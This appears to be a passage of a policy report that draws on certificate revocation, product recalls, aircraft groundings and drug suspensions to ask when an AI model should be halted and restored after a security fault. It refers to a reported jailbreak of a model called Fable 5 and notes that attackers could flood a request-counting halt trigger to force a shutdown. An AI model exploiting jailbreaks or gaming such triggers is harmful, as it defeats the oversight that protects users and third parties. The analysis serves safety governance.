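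Web certificates have an automatic rule for security failures. A certificate is a small file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real website and not an impostor. A certificate authority, which is a company or non-profit, issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site's address. If the authority later finds a fault, it can revoke the certificate. Programs that check for revocation then refuse to connect to the site until its owner installs a new certificate.

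The CA/Browser Forum, a body of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the deadlines for revoking web certificates. An authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if someone has stolen the certificate's secret key, or if the check on who controls the web address proves unreliable. It has five days for most other faults, such as incorrect information or a breach of the technical rules. Before 2018, it had 24 hours for all faults. Someone still has to establish that a fault exists, but after that the authority may not weigh the danger of leaving the certificate in place against the disruption of revoking it.

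Browser makers enforce the rule by threatening to stop trusting an authority's certificates, which would destroy its business. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large authority, after repeated compliance failures, including late revocations.

Strict deadlines are attractive because a certificate authority that could judge each case for itself would be tempted to decide that most faults could wait. It earns its money from the website owners whom a revocation would annoy, while the sites' visitors, who are the people at risk, pay it nothing.

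### Let's Encrypt and DigiCert

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, found a bug in its software on 29 February 2020. Website owners can publish a record stating which authorities may issue certificates for their address, and every authority must check this record shortly before issuing. When a request covered several addresses that needed a fresh check, the software checked one of them several times and did not check the rest. The bug affected about 3 million certificates, 2.6 per cent of those Let's Encrypt had in use.

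Let's Encrypt asked owners to replace their certificates, and by the five-day deadline it had revoked about 1.7 million. Owners had already replaced most of these, but the total included 445 that Let's Encrypt treated as urgent because the owner's record now barred it from issuing them. It knowingly left more than a million others in place, since revoking them would have broken sites and alarmed visitors. Its certificates last only 90 days, so the rest would soon expire.

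This broke the rule but was sensible, because Let's Encrypt dealt first with the certificates most likely to be illegitimate, and the remaining danger was small and temporary. No browser maker stopped trusting Let's Encrypt.

DigiCert, a commercial authority, had less time in July 2024. One way to prove control of an address is to publish a random code in its public directory entry, and in one version of this method the code must begin with an underscore. Some websites let users create their own sub-addresses, and the underscore prevents a user from creating one that matches the code. Since August 2019, part of DigiCert's system had omitted the underscore. The company considered the chance of an accidental match practically negligible, but a faulty check on who controls an address falls under the 24-hour deadline.

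The fault affected 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. DigiCert told them on 29 July that they had a day to replace the certificates. Some could do it in minutes, but others had installed the certificates by hand on many machines or needed approval before changing systems that ran hospitals or telephone networks. Alegeus, which processes payments for health benefits, sued, and a federal court in Utah temporarily barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. DigiCert then gave customers in exceptional circumstances, such as operators of critical infrastructure, until 3 August.

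The deadline was far too short for this fault, which had existed for almost five years without any known misuse. A few more days would have added almost no danger. The rule set the same deadline for a missing underscore as for a check that an impostor had actually defeated, because it sorted faults by type and not by how much harm they could do. A court and then DigiCert itself therefore used their own judgement, under greater time pressure than if the rule had allowed for it.

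### What the certificate industry changed

The organizations that maintain the rule responded mainly by making revocation less disruptive. In 2025, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began requiring certificate authorities to have a tested plan for mass revocation. The CA/Browser Forum adopted a similar requirement later that year. Both kept the 24-hour and five-day deadlines.

The Forum also voted to shorten the life of certificates in stages, from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and 47 in 2029. A site that has to renew that often will need software to do it, and the same software can replace a revoked certificate. Let's Encrypt also has a system in which a website's server regularly checks when it should renew. If the authority needs to revoke a certificate, it can tell the server to renew immediately, and the server fetches a new one before the old one stops working.

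These changes reduce the harm of a false alarm, but they don't help the authority recognise one. They work well where replacement is easy. They also preserve the threat that keeps authorities honest. A general exception for important customers would weaken that threat, because many customers would claim to be important.

### What carries over to AI

Certificate revocation resembles the halt of an AI model more closely than a market halt does. In both cases someone has found a security fault, attackers might exploit it, and customers who did nothing wrong lose a service. The main difference is that a new certificate does the same job as the old one, whereas a customer who loses a model has to move to one that behaves differently. Developers could still prepare for a halt as others prepare for revocation, by helping customers set up and test automatic switching between models.

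DigiCert's case suggests that the type of fault alone should not trigger a halt. A rule to halt after any universal jailbreak would require the same response to a jailbreak known to only one researcher, on a weak model, as to a public one that gives attackers help they can't get elsewhere. A rule to halt after any theft of model weights would be worse, because halting the service usually wouldn't affect the thief's copy.

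The magnet effect probably applies only partly to AI models. In a market, hurried selling lowers the price that triggers the halt. Customers who hear that a model may soon go offline might rush to finish their work, but this doesn't make a jailbreak more severe. The feedback would return if the trigger counted suspicious requests, because attackers who expected a halt would send more of them while they could. A hostile group could also send enough to shut down the model deliberately. Clapham's finding that published and secret thresholds worked equally well offers little reassurance about this risk, since the traders in that study were not trying to cause an interruption.

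Market thresholds that nobody changed have also become less suited to their purpose, as the Dow rose in the 1990s and as Korean shares grew more volatile in 2026. AI thresholds could become outdated faster. A limit on how much help a model may give attackers would need revision whenever another widely available model caught up, and a limit on the number of flagged conversations would become stricter as the service gained users.

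The evidence on the length of halts barely applies to AI models, because a model restarted after a fixed time could still have the same fault.

The practice of rehearsing halts does carry over to AI models. US exchanges test their circuit breakers several times a year, and the March 2020 delays arose where one market still relied on a telephone call. If a halt reaches one of a model's hosts late, attackers can still get in through that host. A developer can find such delays by practising halts on a test model that nobody depends on.

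## Discretionary halts in product recalls

In the United States, an employee of the company that sold the product usually judges whether a defect calls for a recall. The company knows the product best, but it pays for the recall, so it has a financial reason to wait. Regulators can overrule the company for some products, though they seldom issue a formal order.

### Who can order a recall

If the vehicle regulator, NHTSA, disagrees with a carmaker, it investigates, publishes an initial decision and lets the company respond at a public meeting before it orders a recall. The company can then challenge the order in court. Most disputes end sooner because the company agrees to a recall.

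The FDA's powers differ between products because Congress granted them separately. Congressional Research Service's *The FDA’s Authority to Recall Products* (2010) lists four kinds of product that the agency could then order recalled: infant formula, medical devices, human tissue and tobacco. Congress added most food in 2011. In 2018 it added controlled substances, which are drugs such as opioids that the government restricts because people misuse them. Pink Sheet's *The Quality Lowdown* points out that Congress had not granted such a power after a crisis over the blood thinner heparin a decade earlier. A separate law covers biological products such as vaccines and gene therapies.

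| Product | Who normally decides | What the regulator can order |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Carmaker | A recall, after an investigation and a public meeting |
| Medical devices | Manufacturer | An end to distribution and then a recall, if serious harm or death is reasonably probable |
| Most food | Producer or importer | A recall, if serious harm or death is reasonably probable and the company has declined to act |
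| Controlled substances | Manufacturer | An end to distribution and a recall |
| Other drugs | Manufacturer | No recall; the FDA can ask for one, warn the public or take slower legal action |
| Biological products | Manufacturer | A recall of batches that pose an imminent or substantial hazard; suspension of the licence |

The FDA cannot order companies to recall ordinary drugs. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that the FDA had contacted the maker of Hyland's teething products about a recall because the amount of belladonna, a poisonous plant, varied between them. The company had not agreed, and the agency confirmed that it could not require a recall. The *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would extend the FDA's power to order recalls of controlled substances to all drugs.

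Even where the FDA can order a recall, it rarely does. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counts one use of its power to order food recalls since 2011, in 2018, against dietary supplements containing contaminated kratom, a plant product. Food Safety News' *Food recalls are a changing mix without being mandatory* (2021) counts three. The larger figure probably includes two cases from 2013 in which the FDA began the formal process and the companies recalled their products before it issued an order. The law requires the FDA to give companies that chance. The power may therefore have influenced many more recalls than the FDA has ordered, since companies know the agency may order a recall if they refuse.

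Device makers have similar freedom. George Ball, who studies recalls, writes in *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up* (The Conversation) that companies start nearly all recalls of medical products voluntarily, which gives managers a lot of discretion. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that the FDA assess whether it needs more authority over how manufacturers carry out the device recalls they start.

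### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors (GM) took more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. The switch turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a bump in the road could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

This history comes mainly from a 2014 report by Anton Valukas, a former prosecutor whom GM commissioned to investigate. An engineer approved the ignition switch in 2002 although it did not meet GM's specification. After the Chevrolet Cobalt went on sale in 2004, drivers complained that it stalled. GM's engineers treated this as a matter of customer convenience, because a driver could still steer and brake with some effort. They did not realise that the stall also disabled the airbags. In December 2005 the company advised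 dealers to tell customers to take heavy items off their key rings.

In 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch for new cars but kept the old part number. Investigators who later compared older and newer Cobalts could not tell from the records why the newer ones had fewer airbag failures. By 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper had linked the switch to an airbag failure in a fatal crash. GM had the trooper's report on file, but nobody working on the airbag problem used it. In 2013 an engineer hired by a dead driver's family took the switches apart and discovered the change. GM began the recall in February 2014 and had extended it to about 2.6 million cars by the end of March.

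*Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) cites 124 deaths associated with the defect, the same number as the death claims GM's compensation fund accepted. GM at first acknowledged 13 deaths.

For most of those years, GM failed more through poor organisation than through concealment. Different committees and lawyers each had part of the evidence, and the engineers' early label of "convenience" removed the urgency. Valukas described the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and nobody carried it out. The last two years are harder to excuse, because GM admitted in a 2015 settlement with the Justice Department, under which it paid $900 million, that some of its staff had known by about the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags.

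The regulator, NHTSA, also missed the problem. In 2007 an NHTSA official proposed investigating why airbags in Chevrolet Cobalts were failing, but a review panel decided against it because the number of complaints did not seem unusual.

### Takata's airbags

Takata, a Japanese supplier, sold airbags to most of the world's large carmakers. Its inflators used ammonium nitrate, which can degrade after years of heat and humidity. A degraded inflator can explode with too much force and send pieces of metal into the car's occupants.

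An airbag inflator made by Takata ruptured in a Honda in Alabama in 2004, and both companies treated it as an isolated case. After more ruptures, Honda recalled about 4,000 cars in November 2008. In May 2009, a teenager in Oklahoma died when the airbag in her Honda exploded. Her car was not in the first recall, and Honda widened the recall that summer. NHTSA investigated the timing of the two recalls and closed the investigation in 2010 without finding enough evidence to continue.

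For several years the companies added cars to the recalls a group at a time, as Takata attributed the ruptures to particular faults at its factories. In November 2014 NHTSA asked Takata for a national recall of driver's airbags of the suspect type, and the company refused. It gave way in May 2015 and agreed that the inflators in almost 34 million vehicles were defective. The US recalls eventually covered about 67 million airbags. NHTSA has confirmed at least 28 deaths from the ruptures in the United States, and people have also died in other countries.

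Takata's conduct was worse than GM's. When it pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017, Takata admitted giving carmakers false test data since about 2000. Carmakers were therefore deciding whether to recall cars based on evidence their supplier had falsified. But Honda also had direct evidence from its own customers' crashes, and could have asked much sooner whether a supposedly isolated fault might affect other cars.

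### How long recalls take

GM and Takata are extreme cases, so they are a poor guide to typical delays. Manpreet Hora, Hari Bapuji and Aleda Roth studied 528 US toy recalls by 216 companies between 1993 and 2008. *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall*, in strategy+business, reports that companies issued 62 per cent of the recalls before anyone had reported an injury or damage. These preventive recalls came about 750 days after the toy went on sale, 150 days later than recalls that followed an injury. Toys with design flaws, such as small magnets that a child could pull out and swallow, took about 130 days longer to recall than those with manufacturing faults such as lead paint.

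Hora and colleagues suspect that some companies delay to protect their market value, because investors may read a preventive recall as an admission of guilt. The figures are weak evidence of this because they measure time from the first sale, not from the day the company learned of the defect, and a flaw that has hurt nobody takes longer to find.

A better measure starts when the company becomes aware of the defect. In *The Recall Decision Exposed*, Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) extracted that date from 27 carmakers' written accounts of 2,120 US recalls between 2009 and 2018, and recorded each step from discovery to decision. A senior NHTSA official told them that the agency did not have this information in a form it could analyse, so it could not easily have compared how long different companies took. The dates still come from the companies, which may not admit how early their staff first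 suspected a problem.

Meike Eilert and colleagues found in 2017 that, after NHTSA investigations, car companies took longer to issue recalls when the problem was more severe. Severe problems may need more investigation, but companies also have more to lose by admitting them.

A chief executive's shareholding may also affect how quickly a company starts a recall. Ujjal Mukherjee and colleagues examined 2,144 recalls by 50 listed makers of medical devices between 2002 and 2015. According to Gies College of Business' *CEO stock ownership affects medical device recall timing* (2023), a 2 per cent increase in the chief executive's shareholding was associated with a 26-day delay in starting a recall. This fits the suspicion that people decide more slowly when their own money is at stake, but it is a correlation, and companies whose chief executives own a lot of shares may differ in other ways.

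All these studies cover only defects that eventually led to recalls. They omit defects that companies concealed and those that managers are still debating. A list of recalls compiled in 2013 would have omitted GM's switch, despite nearly a decade of complaints. The longest delays are therefore the most likely to be missing, so the average delays probably make companies look faster than they are. The studies also omit reports that managers investigated and rightly dismissed, so nobody can use their data to estimate how often waiting was the correct decision.

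### How managers decide

Experiments avoid part of this problem, because researchers can show every participant the same defect and change one detail. Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018), in *The decision to recall*, interviewed regulators and people in the medical device industry to identify factors that might influence a recall. They then tested those factors on 167 managers at a Fortune 500 device company and repeated the experiment with 614 people recruited online.

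Participants were less likely to recall a device if a doctor could spot the defect before using it. This is reasonable up to a point, since a surgeon will throw away a visibly cracked part, but it relies on every surgeon noticing the defect. A second online study with 372 people tested why detectability mattered. Participants thought a detectable defect would do less harm to patients, and this belief affected their decisions more than the expected cost of the recall did.

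More troubling, participants were also more likely to recall a device when they understood the root cause of the defect. Knowing the cause helps a company decide which units to recall and how to repair them, but an unexplained defect is no less dangerous to patients. GM's cars stayed on the road for years while its investigators tried to explain why the airbags had failed. An AI developer could make the same mistake of waiting for an explanation, since it may be able to reproduce a jailbreak long before it understands why the jailbreak works.

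The managers in the experiment had no sales to protect, so the results suggest that delay has causes other than greed. The experiment can't show how they would behave with their own careers and products at risk.

Experts can also disagree about a recall long afterwards. In a passage that Roddel quotes, Mukherjee and colleagues cite Toyota's recall over unintended acceleration as an example of dangerous delay, associated with 37 deaths. Ball and colleagues cite the same recall, of almost ten million vehicles, as one that was perhaps unnecessary.

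### Investors and the timing of recalls

Companies often anticipate a recall months or years before they announce it, according to Gao, Xie and colleagues, who studied how carmakers adjust their advertising before recalls. That gives companies time to choose a convenient moment for the announcement.

Mukherjee and colleagues used a statistical model to identify clusters among 3,117 US car recalls from 1966 to 2013, in which one company's recall prompted others. They classed each recall as leading or following. Roddel reports that 73 per cent of the recalls fell into clusters. A cluster typically began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days, and contained 7.6 recalls after the leading one. The leading company's share price penalty was up to 67 per cent larger than the followers'. A company with a defect to announce therefore has a reason to wait for a competitor to go first.

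Some of this bunching could arise without companies deliberately timing their recalls. The 3,117 recalls average one every five or six days overall and about one every four days inside a cluster, which is not a large difference. Several carmakers may also buy the same faulty part and learn about the defect together. The larger penalty for going first is fairly good evidence that companies have a motive to wait, but the clusters are weaker evidence that they act on it.

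Delaying a recall can also hurt a company's share price. In the device study, a further three weeks' delay nearly doubled the average fall. The effect was strongest for the most dangerous defects and not significant for minor ones. Eilert and colleagues also found that investors punished delay. Investors thus seem to penalise companies both for recalling first and for recalling late, but a manager may feel sure of the first penalty and hope to avoid the second. The model in *Before It's Too Late* predicts that a profit-maximising company will consider delaying when it notices a defect early or when media coverage would hurt its sales more. Data from the car industry supported the model.

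Kaitlin Wowak, one of Mukherjee's co-authors, recommends making carmakers report the date on which they first learned of a defect, as the FDA already requires for drugs and medical devices. Outsiders can check that date against complaints, emails and test results. But the study of device makers' chief executives found delays even though device makers already report the date, so disclosure alone won't remove the motive to wait.

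### Whether recalls prevent harm

Delay matters only if recalls make people safer, and the evidence suggests that car recalls do. In *Do vehicle recalls reduce the number of accidents?* (2011), Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva combined US accident records with recall data. They grouped drivers by vehicle model and compared the groups over time, because the records covered different drivers each year. A 10 per cent increase in a model's recall rate reduced its accidents by 0.78 to 1.6 per cent.

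The pattern of the results makes it more plausible that recalls prevent accidents. Recalls classed as hazardous prevented more accidents than other recalls did. The effect was especially strong for injury accidents in which the recalled vehicle was probably at fault, and much weaker for accidents that only damaged property. Models whose owners had more of the repairs done also had fewer accidents in later years, though owners who respond to a recall letter may be more careful drivers anyway.

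A recall may also push a company to build better cars. *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, by Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, covers 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011. Larger recalls led to fewer later injuries and recalls, partly because the cars became more reliable.

Many owners of recalled cars never have them repaired. NHTSA's data suggest that about 62 per cent get repaired after several notices, although 87 per cent of Americans in one survey said they complied with recalls most or all of the time. Reminders help. The American Marketing Association's *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (2021) describes an online NHTSA campaign that led to an average of 20,712 extra repairs per non-airbag recall, and more per airbag recall, in its first year.

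The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more sceptical about the benefit of recalls. Using figures from about 2004, it estimated that carmakers spent well over $12 billion a year in the United States on recalls and related repairs. That figure includes the whole warranty budget, so it overstates the cost of safety recalls, but the studies of accidents don't count the cost at all.

### The pause of Elevidys

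Sarepta Therapeutics sells Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting genetic disease. Patients receive it as a single infusion, so a halt can protect only those who haven't had it yet. In 2025 two boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after treatment. In June Sarepta stopped shipments for patients who couldn't walk while experts considered whether drugs that suppress the immune system would reduce the risk. It continued to supply patients who could walk.

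A third patient then died in a trial of another Sarepta therapy, which treated a different form of muscular dystrophy but used the same type of virus to carry the gene. On 18 July the FDA asked the company to voluntarily stop all shipments of Elevidys, and the company refused. The agency also ordered a halt to trials of Sarepta's therapies for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, which it could do because those products were still experimental.

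Sarepta (2025) defended its refusal in a letter to patients the next day. The company said it had no new safety information about patients who could walk, and that the third patient had received a different product, at a different dose, made by a different process. Nearly 1,000 people had received Elevidys, and the company argued that families and doctors should make the choice. It also complained that it had learned of the FDA's intention from the news.

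Two days later, Sarepta (2025) changed its mind and announced that it would temporarily pause all US shipments from the close of business on 22 July, to give it time to answer the FDA's questions and finish new safety warnings. It described the pause as voluntary and "proactive", but the FDA could have moved to suspend the product's licence if Sarepta had continued to refuse.

The FDA meanwhile investigated the June death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received Elevidys. It concluded that the treatment had not caused the death and recommended resuming shipments for patients who could walk, according to *Sarepta to Resume ELEVIDYS Shipments to Ambulatory Patients* (2025), published on 29 July by the patients' organisation PPMD. The full pause had lasted about a week. The pause for other patients became permanent later that year, when the FDA removed them from the approved use.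 The FDA also required a study of about 200 patients and its most prominent type of warning, about liver injury, which applies to everyone still eligible.

Sarepta was right that the two groups might need different treatment, but its refusal was hard to defend, because delaying a one-off infusion by a week does most patients little harm, while a fatal reaction is irreversible. In its letter, the company did not mention the Brazilian boy, who had died the month before. Even if it had good reason to think the treatment did not cause his death, a short pause would have let the FDA check.

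The FDA's approach has weaknesses too. It combined deaths from two products and asked for a wider halt than the one it supported ten days later. But if the agency had waited until it was certain about each patient group, more patients would have received the infusion. Asking for a full halt and then quickly exempting the lower-risk group was a reasonable use of judgement.

The episode isn't enough to establish how investors treat a company that resists a halt. *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) reports that Sarepta had lost most of its market value over two years and that sales of Elevidys were declining. The deaths, the narrower approval and new competitors could explain much of both declines, even without the three-day refusal.

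### Recalls of AI medical devices

AI medical devices have been recalled, though most are specialised tools for jobs such as reading scans. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6.3 per cent, accounted for 182 recalls. Most of these recalls, 109, concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement.

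About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all devices that used the same route to market. That figure is a share of recalls. Only 3.4 per cent of the devices had a recall in their first year, and some devices had several. More than half of the recalls, 108, were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

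Devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no published test on patients or patient data, were more likely to be recalled. Listed companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Alternatively, large companies may sell more units and have better systems for collecting complaints, in which case a high number of recalls could partly reflect vigilance.

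*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found a less certain link between validation and recalls. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent for those with one. After adjustment for other differences, the estimated risk of recall within a year for a typical device was 4.9 per cent without a clinical study and 3.7 per cent with one, but the ranges around these estimates overlapped so widely that there might be no difference. Problems with how people used the device had a stronger link to recalls, though that estimate was also imprecise.

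Neither study captures every failure. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls. A company that finds a fault in its software can sometimes fix it without announcing the fault, which may protect patients sooner but leaves doctors unaware that earlier results could be wrong.

### Arguments for and against discretion

The best argument for leaving recalls to judgement is that a count of incidents can't distinguish one hazard from another. Two deaths among patients who could not walk justified stopping Elevidys for them, but did not establish the same risk for other patients. In the accident study, recalls that someone had classed as hazardous prevented more accidents, so human assessments of severity are informative.

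However, assessors can use context to excuse inaction. GM's engineers classified a stall as an inconvenience, which was plausible because the car could still be steered, but GM kept that classification despite years of contrary evidence. Discretion works better when someone has to revisit the original judgement as new evidence arrives, preferably someone who did not make it.

Critics of leaving recalls to the seller's discretion point to its conflict of interest. The findings on chief executives' shares and on the penalty for recalling first support this criticism, although both are correlations. But giving the decision to a regulator would not have been enough at GM or Takata. NHTSA had no sales to protect, yet it declined to investigate the Cobalt and closed its first Takata inquiry. It depended on information that the companies had not shared or, in Takata's case, had falsified.

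Slow escalation is the stronger objection, because it also affects honest companies. At GM, engineers, lawyers and committees could each wait for another group to finish its work. A deadline for deciding whether to recall would have addressed this without dictating the decision. The existing five-day deadline for carmakers doesn't, because it starts only when the company concludes that there is a safety defect, and GM could postpone that conclusion for years. A deadline that began with the first credible report of a disabled airbag would have been harder to avoid.

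It may also help to let more than one party stop sales. In the toy study, retailers and distributors issued recalls much sooner than toy companies did. Retailers hear from customers first, which probably explains part of the gap, but they also don't have to admit that their own design was at fault. The cloud companies that sell access to AI models are in a similar position, and Amazon's researchers reported the jailbreak of Fable 5.

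## What must be shown before service resumes

Whoever halts a model also has to decide what would justify switching it back on. Other suspended services and products have returned under four kinds of condition:

- Fixed time: service resumes after a set period, even if nothing has changed.
- Verified repair: the supplier fixes the fault, and someone checks the fix.
- Restriction and monitoring: the product returns with its hazard still present, but for fewer people and under closer watch.
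- Negotiated terms: the supplier and the authority behind the halt agree on what the supplier will do.

| Condition | Case | Who set it | Could users know it at the start? | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | US market-wide trading halt | Exchanges, with the SEC's approval | Yes, to the minute | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day |
| Verified repair | Boeing 737 MAX 9, 2024 | Aviation regulator | In outline | 18 days until the regulator approved the inspection |
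| Verified repair | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20 | Aviation regulator | No | 20 months |
| Restriction and monitoring | The drug natalizumab, 2005–06 | FDA, with the manufacturer | No | About 15 months |
| Negotiated terms | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority, after talks with OpenAI | No, but the authority published them within two weeks | Four weeks |

One return can combine several of these. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier and a set of promises to the government.

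### Markets: a fixed time

Even a fixed-time rule can include a check that the market is ready. When a 15-minute market halt ends, each share reopens through an auction. The exchange collects buy and sell orders during the halt, then finds the price at which the most shares can trade. If the auction after a pause in a single share would produce a price outside set limits, the exchange waits another five minutes and widens the limits.

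A market can still be in trouble when its exchange reopens on schedule, as when prices fell further after the March 2020 halts. Exchanges can accept this because the pause itself is the remedy.

A jailbreak works just as well after a pause as before it, so halting a model for a fixed period makes sense only if someone will use the time. For example, hospitals and banks might need ten days to repair a software flaw that the model has learned to exploit.

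### Aircraft: a verified repair

Grounding is aviation's nearest equivalent to a recall. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can forbid airlines to fly a type of aircraft until it is satisfied that the aircraft are safe. A grounding is easier to enforce than a car recall because an airline that ignores it can lose its licence.

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. The two crashes killed 346 people. On 13 March the FAA grounded the type after wreckage and satellite data pointed to a possible shared cause. The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), had no expiry date and listed no repairs, because nobody yet knew what needed repairing. Aircraft already in the air could land but not take off again. The FAA could still permit flights without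 passengers for storage, testing and repairs.

Investigators eventually identified seven safety issues. The best known was an automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the checks on Boeing's new software. Engineers tested how it behaved when components failed, crews from four airlines tried it, and auditors examined how Boeing had written it. The FAA then flew the aircraft, while regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped it evaluate the new pilot training. A panel of experts who had not been involved in the original approval reviewed every proposed change.

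The FAA lifted the order in November 2020, after what it describes as a 20-month review. Airlines still had to install the software, reroute some wiring, test a sensor system and make a trial flight with each aircraft before carrying passengers, according to the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020).

The 2024 grounding was much shorter. On 5 January a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the next day the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft. The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024) barred each aircraft from flying until its operator had inspected it and made any necessary corrections, so airlines knew from the first day what kind of condition they had to meet.

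Boeing proposed an inspection procedure, but on 12 January the FAA (2024) refused to approve it without data from inspections of 40 aircraft. On 24 January the FAA (2024) approved a procedure that required airlines to check the bolts, guide tracks and fittings, retighten fasteners and repair any damage. Each aircraft could return to service as soon as it passed, and airlines began flying them again within days.

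The 2019 fault was harder to verify than a missing bolt, which a mechanic can see, because the fault lay in the design and its danger depended partly on how pilots would react.

However, the 2024 inspection covered the aircraft but not the factory that had built them. US accident investigators at the NTSB concluded in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that four bolts had been missing. Factory workers had opened the panel for a repair without recording it, so nobody inspected it after they closed it. The same weaknesses in training and oversight could have caused very different defects. The FAA addressed these weaknesses separately by refusing to let Boeing expand 737 MAX production until it had resolved its quality problems, and that limit stayed in place after the aircraft returned to service.

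An AI developer can divide the work in the same way. Blocking a reported jailbreak is like replacing the bolts. If the report also shows that the developer tests its safeguards badly, correcting that may take months, and outsiders can supervise the work while the repaired model runs. Running the model during that time is reasonable only if the immediate repair is reliable enough by itself.

### Natalizumab: restriction and monitoring

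The FDA approved natalizumab (Tysabri), a drug for multiple sclerosis, in November 2004. Within weeks, its manufacturer, Biogen Idec, reported the first cases of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain infection that usually causes death or severe disability. After three trial patients developed PML, Biogen withdrew the drug in February 2005 and the FDA halted the trials.

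Biogen could not repair the drug. Natalizumab works by keeping immune cells out of the brain, which may also help the virus spread there. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, a re-examination of the trial patients confirmed no further cases. Psychiatric Times reported that FDA staff still considered the risk "not well quantified". In March 2006, all 12 members of an advisory panel nevertheless voted to bring the drug back, though five opposed making it a first-choice treatment.

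The FDA approved the drug's return that June, mainly for patients whom other treatments had failed. Patients, doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres all had to join a registry called TOUCH. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, by Jones and Katz, describes the registry's controls. Staff complete a checklist before each monthly infusion, and any worrying answer stops the infusion until the prescribing doctor gives specific permission. If Biogen does not receive the checklist, it generally sends no more of the drug for that patient.

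The early rate of PML among Tysabri patients was much lower than the rate found later. In 2009 Biogen's head of drug safety reported six cases among about 52,000 patients, or 0.12 per 1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of 1 per 1,000 (figures published in Practical Neurology). But only 6,800 of those patients had taken the drug for two years or more, and the risk rises with the length of treatment. Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri* (2024) reports registry figures showing that the US rate climbed to about 2.2 per 1,000 by 2015 and then levelled off, with 246 confirmed cases by 2023.

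The registry's main achievement was helping doctors learn which patients were in danger. It showed that long treatment and earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system both raised the risk. A 2019 analysis of its data also linked longer gaps between doses to a lower risk, according to *Long-term effects of natalizumab on MRI activity and clinical outcomes*. Antibodies to the virus were an especially useful indicator of risk. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) cites estimates ranging from 1 in 10,000 for patients without antibodies to 1 in 113 for those with high levels after two to four years of treatment.

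Yet doctors did not have to run the antibody test or report its result to the company, an omission that *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* calls unacceptable. Jones and Katz, who worked at the FDA, were also unsure about the programme and ended their presentation by asking, "Does it really help?" Without a comparable group of patients outside the registry, it is hard to tell how many infections the programme prevented.

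A first month without incident after a model returns is weak evidence of safety, because attackers may need longer to find another way in. The argument for accepting the remaining risk is weaker for a model than for a medical treatment. A patient with multiple sclerosis could accept the danger of an infection in exchange for fewer relapses, but the victims of a cyberattack did not agree to the risk and may never have used the model.

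### ChatGPT in Italy: negotiated terms

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 without listing the conditions for the service's return. It met OpenAI in early April and published its conditions a week later, with a deadline of 30 April for most of them. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data to train its models, let people object to that use, and ask users their age. It also had to let people have ChatGPT's false statements about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible.

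OpenAI restored access on 28 April. At first, the age check relied on users to state that they were adults, or that they were over 13 and had a parent's consent. The authority had given OpenAI until the end of September to introduce a stronger system. The authority continued its investigation after the service returned, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million over its handling of personal data. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

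Because the authority negotiated, it could settle for something achievable. If it had insisted that ChatGPT stop making false statements about people, the service might still be unavailable in Italy. The officials who reportedly wanted unbreakable safeguards on Fable 5 in June 2026 were making a similarly impossible demand.

The drawback is that the stronger side can demand terms that have little to do with the hazard. Anthropic's promise of staff and computing power for joint research with the US government may be worthwhile, but it did not make the reported jailbreak harder to use. A developer losing money every day will agree to a lot, and outsiders can't easily tell which terms made the model safer. Publishing the terms early, as the Italian authority did, reduces this problem.

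### What counts as repairing a model

No developer can show that a model has no jailbreaks left, so "repaired" has to mean something less than that.

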